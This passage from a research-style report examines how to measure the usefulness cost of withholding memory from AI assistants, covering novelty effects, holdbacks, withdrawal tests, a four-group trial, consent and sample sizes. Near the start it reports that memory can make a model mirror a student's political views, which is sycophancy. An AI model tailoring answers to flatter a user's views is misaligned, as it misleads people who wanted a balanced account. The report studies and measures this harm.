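Jain and colleagues also asked the students to compare explanations of political topics written with and without their past chats. The explanations moved closer to a student's own views only when the model had correctly inferred those views, and the shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A student might call this a better answer, so a simple preference test would record it as a gain from memory, but it isn't a gain if the student wanted a balanced account.

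### How far developers can reduce the harms

The GPT 5.1 result is encouraging because it shows that a model can receive a memory profile without becoming measurably more sycophantic. Jain and colleagues also suggest that models may be able to detect when they are mirroring a user, which would let developers intervene in tasks where agreement does harm. Such fixes would make memory more useful overall, so an assistant would lose more usefulness when memory is switched off.

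Irrelevant references have proved harder to remove. Hu and colleagues tried filtering the retrieved memories and compressing them before the model answered. Both methods only partly solved the problem, and they often made the assistant worse at using relevant memories. With either method, it still scored far below an assistant without memory.

Another approach is to store less. In and colleagues propose not storing one-off conversations, so that a limited store has room for long projects. The software kept substantially more of the facts users later needed when one-off conversations were identified in advance, but the improvement was small when it had to identify them itself. In and colleagues did not test whether storing less also reduces irrelevant references.

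A developer could also withhold memory only for the requests where it does the most harm. For example, an assistant could use its memory to recommend a camera part, but ignore it when the user asks who was at fault in an argument. A paired test with separate results for each kind of request would show which kinds are better answered without memory.

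## Separating lasting value from novelty

A paired test compares two answers at one moment, but the value of memory changes over months of use. Suppose people who received memory yesterday rate their assistant two points higher on a 100-point scale than people without it. The gain might last for years, or it might come from novelty and fade within a month. Anyone deciding whether to withhold memory permanently needs to know how much of the gain will last.

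### Why early results can mislead in both directions

A novelty effect is a temporary change in behaviour or ratings caused by a feature being new. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, contrast it with primacy, in which use grows as people adopt a feature. In one of their examples, an experiment on Microsoft's news page replaced the button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank every day. The researchers believe people kept clicking because they expected Outlook.com, then learned that the button had changed. Microsoft ended the experiment early.

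Novelty effects can come from confusion as well as from interest. New users of memory might ask an assistant what it knows about them just to see the answer, which would add to engagement without helping with any task. Memory is a big change that users explore in the first few days, a kind that *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) lists among those most prone to novelty effects.

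Memory may also become more useful over time, because a list of saved memories starts empty and fills as the user talks. Users learn how to use it too, for example that they can write "my setup" instead of naming a camera. Usefulness may grow faster if the user imports memories from another assistant, or if the assistant has chat-history reference, which can draw on years of old chats from the first day.

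*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Most thought that novelty effects are common, but that a change rarely helps at first and does harm later, or the reverse. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision made after two weeks would have matched the one made after two months.

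That is reassuring for a company deciding whether to launch a feature, since it mainly needs to know whether the effect is positive. Estimating the usefulness cost requires the size of the effect, which is much less stable. When Pinterest tested notification badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Either figure would have justified launching the badges, but the early one was almost three times the later one.

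### A formula for the effect over time

One way to combine the two processes is

effect(t) = v(1 − e^(−t/a)) + n·e^(−t/b)

Here *t* is the number of weeks since the user received memory. The lasting value builds up toward *v*, reaching 63% of it after *a* weeks. The novelty effect is *n* at launch and fades to 37% of that after *b* weeks.

Suppose that v and n are each 2 points on the rating scale, a is 8 weeks and b is 2 weeks. With a at 8 weeks, memory reaches half its lasting value in about five and a half weeks. These numbers are invented, but the slow growth is realistic. According to the workshop's participants, when a social media company changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its long-term size.

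| Weeks with memory | Lasting value so far | Novelty remaining | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 1.26 | 0.04 | 1.30 |
| 26 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 1.92 |

The effects at launch and at week 26 are nearly equal, but novelty accounts for all of the effect at launch and for almost none of it at week 26. With only those two readings, an analyst might conclude that memory had been worth about two points all along. One who stopped at week 4 would see the effect fall by almost half and might dismiss memory as a fad, even though its lasting value would soon more than double.

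A four-week trial would find an average effect of 1.3 points, which is below the lasting value of 2 points even though two-thirds of the measured effect would be novelty. Zeppieri measured Heero's 20% rise in retention over four weeks, so that figure could overstate or understate memory's lasting effect, even if memory caused the whole increase.

One platform at the workshop discards the first few days of data to deal with novelty. In this example, discarding the whole first week would lower the four-week average to about 1.2 points, further from the true value of 2, and more than half of that average would still come from novelty. Discarding early data works when an effect starts high and settles, but not when a second process slowly raises it.

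The formula also assumes that the lasting value, v, stays constant. Outdated facts accumulate in a memory store along with useful ones, so v could peak and then decline. A company would detect the decline only if it kept measuring after the curve appeared to have levelled off.

### Long holdbacks

The simplest remedy is to keep a holdback and wait for the novelty to fade. A holdback is a randomly chosen group that a company leaves without a feature after everyone else has received it. By week 26 in the example, the novelty has gone and the groups differ by 1.92 points, which is close to the lasting value.

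Companies can run holdbacks for years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) analysed a nine-year advertising experiment that set aside a random 0.5% of users. In a presentation of the research under the same title, Collis identifies these users as a Facebook holdout group and explains that the long period matters because people can take a while to adjust their behaviour.

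A holdback on memory would have several weaknesses:

- The feature changes during the test. A holdback that began in 2024 would have compared no memory with three successive versions of ChatGPT's memory. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, since the result can't be credited to any one version. It matters less for a decision about safety, because a developer mainly wants to know what users would lose if memory disappeared today.
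- People leave. An average over active users can then mislead, as in the earlier example of weekly messages. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, warn about this survivorship bias and about trends that only appear to be real.
- The members of the holdback who care most about memory may move to a rival, and those who remain would then show little loss.
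- The company has to maintain an old version of its product and give some of its customers what it believes is a worse service.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, show how badly survivorship bias can distort a measure that covers only active users. They simulated a streaming service that puts advertisements between videos. Clicks per active user rose by 0.32 in the first week, then settled at almost no change (0.02). But the advertisements also drove people away, so the expected total clicks per user over their remaining time with the service fell by 0.70. Recording zeros for people who leave solves this for clicks or messages but not for ratings, which the company would have to collect by contacting those people.

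### Comparing early and late joiners

Waiting 26 weeks shows the size of the lasting effect, but not how much of the early effect was novelty. To find out, a company can randomly assign some users to get memory at the start and others to get it later, for example in week 8. From then on, both groups use memory with the same model in the same season, and differ only in how long they have had it.

In week 8 of the example, the early group's effect is 1.30 points and the late group's is 2.00. The difference, −0.70, is the change in the effect since launch. It combines a loss of 1.96 points of novelty with a gain of 1.26 points of lasting value, so a company that took it as the amount of novelty that had worn off would underestimate that amount. By week 26, a comparison with users who had just received memory would give a difference of only −0.08, as if nothing had changed.

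The method works better for features that stay the same while users get used to them. With memory, the software changes too, because it has more information about the early group. An extra group can separate the effect of users getting used to memory from the effect of the software having more information. The software builds a memory store for these users from the start but doesn't use it until week 8.

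| Group, measured in week 8 | Memory store | Novelty | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had memory from the start | 8 weeks | Mostly gone | 1.30 |
| Got memory in week 8, empty store | None | Fresh | 2.00 |
| Got memory in week 8, store already built | 8 weeks | Fresh | 3.26 |

The two groups that got memory in week 8 differ only in their stores, so the gap of 1.26 points is the value of eight weeks of stored information. The two groups with full stores differ only in how new memory is to them, so the gap of 1.96 points is the part of the novelty effect that has faded. This assumes that memory's value grows only because of the store. If users also learn to use memory better, the second gap would be smaller and the company would underestimate the novelty effect.

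Google developed a variant in which the comparison group changes every day. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) compared people who saw a new arrangement of search advertisements for months with people drawn from a large pool each day to see it for that day only. Both groups saw the same advertisements on the day of the comparison, so any difference in clicks came from what the first group had learned. For ten changes to the advertising system, people's willingness to click followed a roughly exponential curve before settling at a new level.

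One-day exposure would work badly for testing memory. A list of saved memories would be almost empty after a day, and users would surely notice if their assistant could suddenly recall old chats and then lost that ability the next morning. A company testing memory would do better to move whole groups of users onto it at intervals of several weeks.

### Post-period tests

Hohnhold and colleagues also used a post-period, when both groups get the same version of the product after the experiment ends. The advertisements no longer differ, so any remaining difference in behaviour comes from what people experienced during the experiment. Google found that this gave reliable and repeatable measurements of how users had changed. These studies typically lasted about three months, and partly because of them, the company halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search page over two years.

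The meaning of a post-period result depends on whether both groups then have memory on or off. If memory is off for everyone, the result shows whether having memory has changed people's habits. Former users of memory might write vaguer requests than people who never had it, and get worse answers for a while. That is useful to know before withdrawing memory, but it doesn't measure how much memory helped while it was on. If memory is on for everyone, the post-period compares early and late joiners, which again mixes fading novelty with the effect of a growing store of memories.

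The results also arrive late, because the post-period can't start until the experiment has finished. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) presents its methods as useful beyond advertising. They would be useful for studying memory as long as the analysis treated the growing store of memories as a separate cause.

### The difference-in-differences estimator

Splitting users into many groups requires changes to a company's testing software and leaves fewer people in each group. Sadeghi and colleagues avoid this by using an ordinary A/B test with two groups. Their estimate of how much the effect has changed by week t is

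δ(t) = (T_t − T_1) − (C_t − C_1)

T_t and C_t are the average outcomes in week t for the groups with and without the feature, and T_1 and C_1 are the first-week averages. The earlier comparison of America and Europe used the same subtraction, but here the groups are assigned at random, so there is less reason to doubt that their outcomes would have changed in the same way without the feature.

The difference-in-differences estimate is more precise than the estimate from staggered groups because it compares each group with itself. Its variance is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where n is the number of users, split evenly among the groups, σ² is the variance of each user's outcome, and ρ is the correlation between a user's outcomes in two different weeks. With k groups that start at different times, the variance is 2kσ²/n, which is seven times as large when ρ is 0.5 and k is 14. In a simulation with a true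 decline of 0.33 a day, the standard error was 0.05 for difference-in-differences and 2.1 for staggered groups.

Simionato and colleagues made better use of staggered groups by combining every available comparison and giving more weight to the more precise ones. In their simulations where users joined at different times, the confidence intervals were half as wide as those from Google's method and about a third as wide as those from difference-in-differences.

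Even a precise estimate will be wrong if something other than user learning changes the effect of memory during the trial. Suppose a company upgrades its model in week 6 and the new model uses memories twice as well. Outcomes would improve more with memory than without it, and the estimator would count the extra improvement as user learning. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for seasonal effects. They consider large seasonal effects rare, but model upgrades are common in AI assistants. A company could keep the same model for everyone in the trial, although few users would accept an outdated one for six months.

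To predict effects beyond the end of a trial, these researchers fit a curve of the form

f(t) = γ + αe^(−βt)

and take γ, the level at which the curve settles, as the long-term effect. The curve can rise or fall, but it can't fall and then rise. Fitted to weekly effects from launch to week 4 in the invented example, it passes within 0.02 points of every reading and settles at about 1.0, half the true lasting value. The close fit would give the company no hint that anything was wrong. It could fit the two-part formula instead, but with four weeks of noisy data, many combinations of v, n, a and b would fit almost equally well. Only later readings can distinguish between them.

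### Withdrawing memory from established users

Another approach is to study users after the novelty has worn off. Once users have had memory for six months, the company pauses it for a randomly chosen half. Those users lose the lasting value immediately, so the company doesn't have to wait for that value to build up.

Medicine has a similar design. *Estimands for Randomized Discontinuation Designs in Oncology* (2025) describes trials in which patients first take the drug, and only those who respond enter a second stage, where researchers randomly assign them to continue the drug or switch to a placebo. Neither the patients nor the doctors know who got which. The US Food and Drug Administration calls this "enrichment" because the trial deliberately includes people who seem to benefit.

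A test of memory would have the same kind of selection, since only people who had kept memory on could lose it. It would measure the effect on people who use memory, which in the earlier example of casual and project users could be 420 seconds a week when the average for everyone was 24. The result would overstate what a typical user would lose, but it would be a good guide to how existing users would respond if a company withdrew memory, as some safety proposals would require.

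Withdrawal also replaces novelty with annoyance. People dislike losing something that worked, and for a while they will write "my setup" and get a generic answer. If s is the number of weeks since the withdrawal, the measured loss might be

loss(s) = L + w·e^(−s/c)

where L is the loss that lasts, w is the initial annoyance and c sets how quickly it fades. If L is 1.92 points, w is 1.5 and c is 3 weeks, the loss is 3.0 points after one week and 2.0 after eight. A two-week withdrawal test would therefore exaggerate the usefulness cost. L itself may fall as people start keeping notes or writing custom instructions, so the later readings are closer to a comparison with the best memory-free alternative.

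The company should pause memory rather than delete the stored data, to limit the harm and make the result easier to interpret. It can then restore memory after the test and see whether ratings recover. A full recovery would suggest that ratings fell because memory was missing, rather than because people had come to like the product less in general.

Withdrawal and introduction tests have different biases, so it is useful to run both. If the gain was 1.9 points at week 26 of an introduction and the loss was 2.0 points eight weeks after a withdrawal, neither novelty nor annoyance would be likely to explain both. A large difference in size between the gain and the loss would show that a temporary reaction was still affecting one result, or that the tests had studied different kinds of user.

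### A trial with four groups

None of these tests compares memory with a good substitute. A trial could do so, and measure novelty as well, by assigning new users at random to four versions of an assistant for 26 weeks:

- **Memory on.** The company announces memory, and it works.
- **Memory silently off.** The assistant has no persistent memory, and the company doesn't mention it.
- **Memory announced but inactive.** Users see the same announcement and settings as people with working memory, but the model receives nothing from earlier conversations. This group plays the role of a placebo group.
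- **Memory off, with good manual tools.** The company explains that the assistant has no memory. It helps users write custom instructions, gives them a notes document they can attach with one click, and provides a search of old chats from which they can copy passages.

All four groups should use the same model, and the assistant should answer honestly when someone asks whether it remembers something. The table continues the invented example, adds invented figures for manual tools, and assumes that all the novelty comes from the announcement.

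| Comparison | What it measures | Week 2 | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, minus silently off | Total effect of introducing memory | 1.18 | 1.92 |
| Announced but inactive, minus silently off | Effect of the announcement | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| On, minus announced but inactive | Effect of the stored information | 0.44 | 1.92 |
| Manual tools, minus silently off | Value of the tools | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| On, minus manual tools | Usefulness cost | 0.88 | 0.62 |

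At week 26, memory adds 1.92 points compared with having nothing in its place, but only 0.62 compared with good note-taking tools. A company that made only the first comparison would overstate the loss of usefulness about threefold. The tools look weak in week 2 because people need time to write their notes, so a short trial would underestimate the tools' value.

The inactive version is an imperfect placebo because users can discover that it has no memory by asking about an earlier conversation. Disappointment could then push their ratings below those of users who were never promised memory, which would make functioning memory look better than it is. Some of the novelty also comes from seeing memory work, which the inactive group never does. The comparison is therefore most useful in the first two or three weeks, before many users have found out. After that, the company should let the novelty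 wear off over time instead of relying on the placebo.

In week 26, the company could run a withdrawal test by pausing memory for a random half of the group that had it and giving that half the manual tools. It would then know both what people gain from receiving memory and what they lose when a safety rule removes it.

### Consent

Companies often delay a new feature for some users without asking them. Silently removing a feature that people rely on, or announcing one that doesn't work, is harder to justify. A user who has told the assistant about a nut allergy might trust it to leave nuts out of a recipe. Users might also trust it to take account of a medication, a custody arrangement or a deadline they have mentioned.

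The company could ask volunteers for consent in advance, telling them that the assistant's memory may be on, off or not working for up to six months, that they won't know which, and that they should repeat anything important to their health or safety. They could leave at any time, and the company would tell them at the end which group they had been in. The version whose memory doesn't work should run for only two or three weeks, since it stops being informative after that and misleads people the most. Anyone moved out of it could join the group with manual tools, as long as the company analysed their data separately.

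Asking for consent changes the results. As with the donated chat histories, the sample will contain too few people with strong privacy concerns, some of whom would be glad to have the assistant's memory turned off. Volunteers who know that memory may be off will also test it, perhaps by asking the assistant for their dog's name. At the end, the company can ask participants to guess which group they were in. If most guess correctly, their ratings could reflect their opinion of memory as an idea, so measures that don't depend on opinion deserve more weight.

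The company needs separate consent to build a memory store for users who don't have memory yet, because it would be compiling a profile that gives them nothing in return for several weeks.

### What to measure

Task success is the most direct outcome. Each week, the company could ask users of a random sample of chats whether they finished what they came to do, and have graders who don't know which group each user is in check some of the results. The sample must include ordinary requests to capture memory's harms too. Users in all four groups could also complete the same few tasks, such as revising a plan they made a month earlier.

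Software can estimate re-provision time, the time users spend repeating information they already gave the assistant, by matching new messages against earlier ones and timing the typing. A fair comparison should also include the time people spend on notes and custom instructions, and the time people with memory enabled spend correcting it. Otherwise, the group with manual tools would seem to save time because its effort took place outside the chat.

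The company can run a blind test in weeks 2 and 26 in which users choose between an answer that used memory and one produced without memory but with the user's notes. The feature's newness has little influence on users who don't know which answer used memory, so a rise in preference for the memory answer between the two dates would mostly reflect a better memory store. The company would still need to check separately for sycophancy.

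Retention belongs in the trial as a secondary outcome, since lock-in can raise it without making the assistant more useful.

### How many people the trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The usual target is 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For a difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₀, each group then needs about

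n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

For a difference of d standard deviations between two averages, the formula is n = 15.7 / d². It assumes equal group sizes, a two-sided test and independent observations.

Suppose that 60% of users without memory stay for three months and that memory raises this to 60.5%. Detecting the change takes about 150,000 users per group, or 600,000 across the trial's four groups. A change to 62% would take only about 9,300 per group, because the number needed falls with the square of the difference. A holdback needs about 75,000 people, because its comparison group is everyone else, whose average is known almost exactly. If the holdback is 0.5% of all users, the product needs 15 million users.

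The diary trial by Sumida and colleagues gives a rough starting point for satisfaction. If functioning memory added 0.56 standard deviations in the 3.8% of rated sessions in which users cued it, and nothing in the rest, the average gain would be 0.021 standard deviations. Detecting a gain of that size would take about 35,000 sessions per group.

Several assumptions behind that number overstate the benefit of memory. The 0.56 comes from comparing successful and unsuccessful replies, not replies with and without memory, and the difference could be due to chance. The calculation also assumes that memory succeeds every time a user needs it. If it succeeds only half the time, the average gain halves and the trial needs 140,000 sessions per group.

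Sessions from the same person are also not independent, because some people give high ratings whatever happens. If each user contributes m sessions and the correlation between them is r, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many sessions as it would if they were independent. With 40 sessions each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 4.9, so a trial that would have needed 35,000 sessions per group needs about 172,000, which means 4,300 users per group instead of 875. Adjusting for ratings that each person gave before the trial would recover some of the lost precision.

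A company can study far fewer sessions if it looks directly at those that need memory. Detecting a difference of 0.56 takes about 50 such sessions per group, which would turn up among roughly 1,300 ordinary ones. The company has to identify them the same way in every group, but memory can affect which sessions qualify. For example, people whose assistant always forgets may stop mentioning the past. Selecting sessions only by the kind of task, or using tasks set in advance, reduces this problem. The company would still need a random sample of the other sessions to measure any harm there.

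The table gives sample sizes for several outcomes. The differences are examples, not predictions.

| Outcome | Difference to detect | Assumption | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month retention | 60% to 60.5% | One result per user | 150,000 users |
| Three-month retention | 60% to 62% | One result per user | 9,300 users |
| Satisfaction, all sessions | 0.021 standard deviations | Independent sessions | 35,000 sessions |
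| Satisfaction, sessions that need memory | 0.56 standard deviations | Independent sessions | 50 sessions |
| Task success | 70% to 75% | One task per user | 1,250 users |
| Re-provision time | 24 seconds a week | Standard deviation of 3 minutes | 880 users |
| Blind preference | 55% against an even split | Independent choices, no ties | 780 choices in total |

These numbers apply to one comparison. A trial that makes three comparisons and splits the 5% risk of a false alarm equally among them needs about a third more people. It also needs more people if participants leave or change their settings. If 10% of the group with memory switch it off, the average effect shrinks by a tenth and the trial needs 23% more people. The company should still count those users in their original group, because removing them would bring back the selection bias that random assignment prevented.

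A large AI company could study six hundred thousand users, but a university could not. A university could still recruit a few thousand people and measure their task success and the time they spend giving the assistant information again. Both measures reflect the usefulness cost more directly than retention does.

### Grading the metrics

The table grades each type of metric on selection bias, novelty, switching costs and the fairness of the alternative. Novelty includes the annoyance of losing a feature. The alternative is fair if people without the memory feature get good substitutes and time to learn them. "Strong" means the method largely avoids the problem, and "weak" means the problem could produce most of the result.

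Before-and-after figures such as Heero's get the lowest grades because too many other things can change at once. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) describes the same problem with language model updates. Opt-out rates do better on novelty only because a company can measure them years after launch, and defaults still distort them. Novelty and switching costs barely affect paired answers, but these earn a strong grade for fairness only when the memory-free answer is generated with the context a user would have supplied.

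| Metric | Selection | Novelty | Switching costs | Fairness of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in and opt-out rates | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Engagement before and after launch | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Retention in a short A/B test | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Retention in a long holdback | Strong | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| Delayed release in some regions | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial |
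| Price users accept to give memory up | Strong if offers are random | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Ratings in a short user study | Strong if randomised | Weak | Strong | Usually weak |
| Users' choices between paired answers | Partial; depends on the requests | Strong | Strong | Weak, or strong with context supplied |
| Task success after random withdrawal | Partial; only people who kept memory on | Weak at first, strong after about eight weeks | Strong | Partial, or strong with manual tools |
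| Task success and re-provision time in the four-group trial | Strong among people who consent | Strong by week 26 | Strong | Strong |
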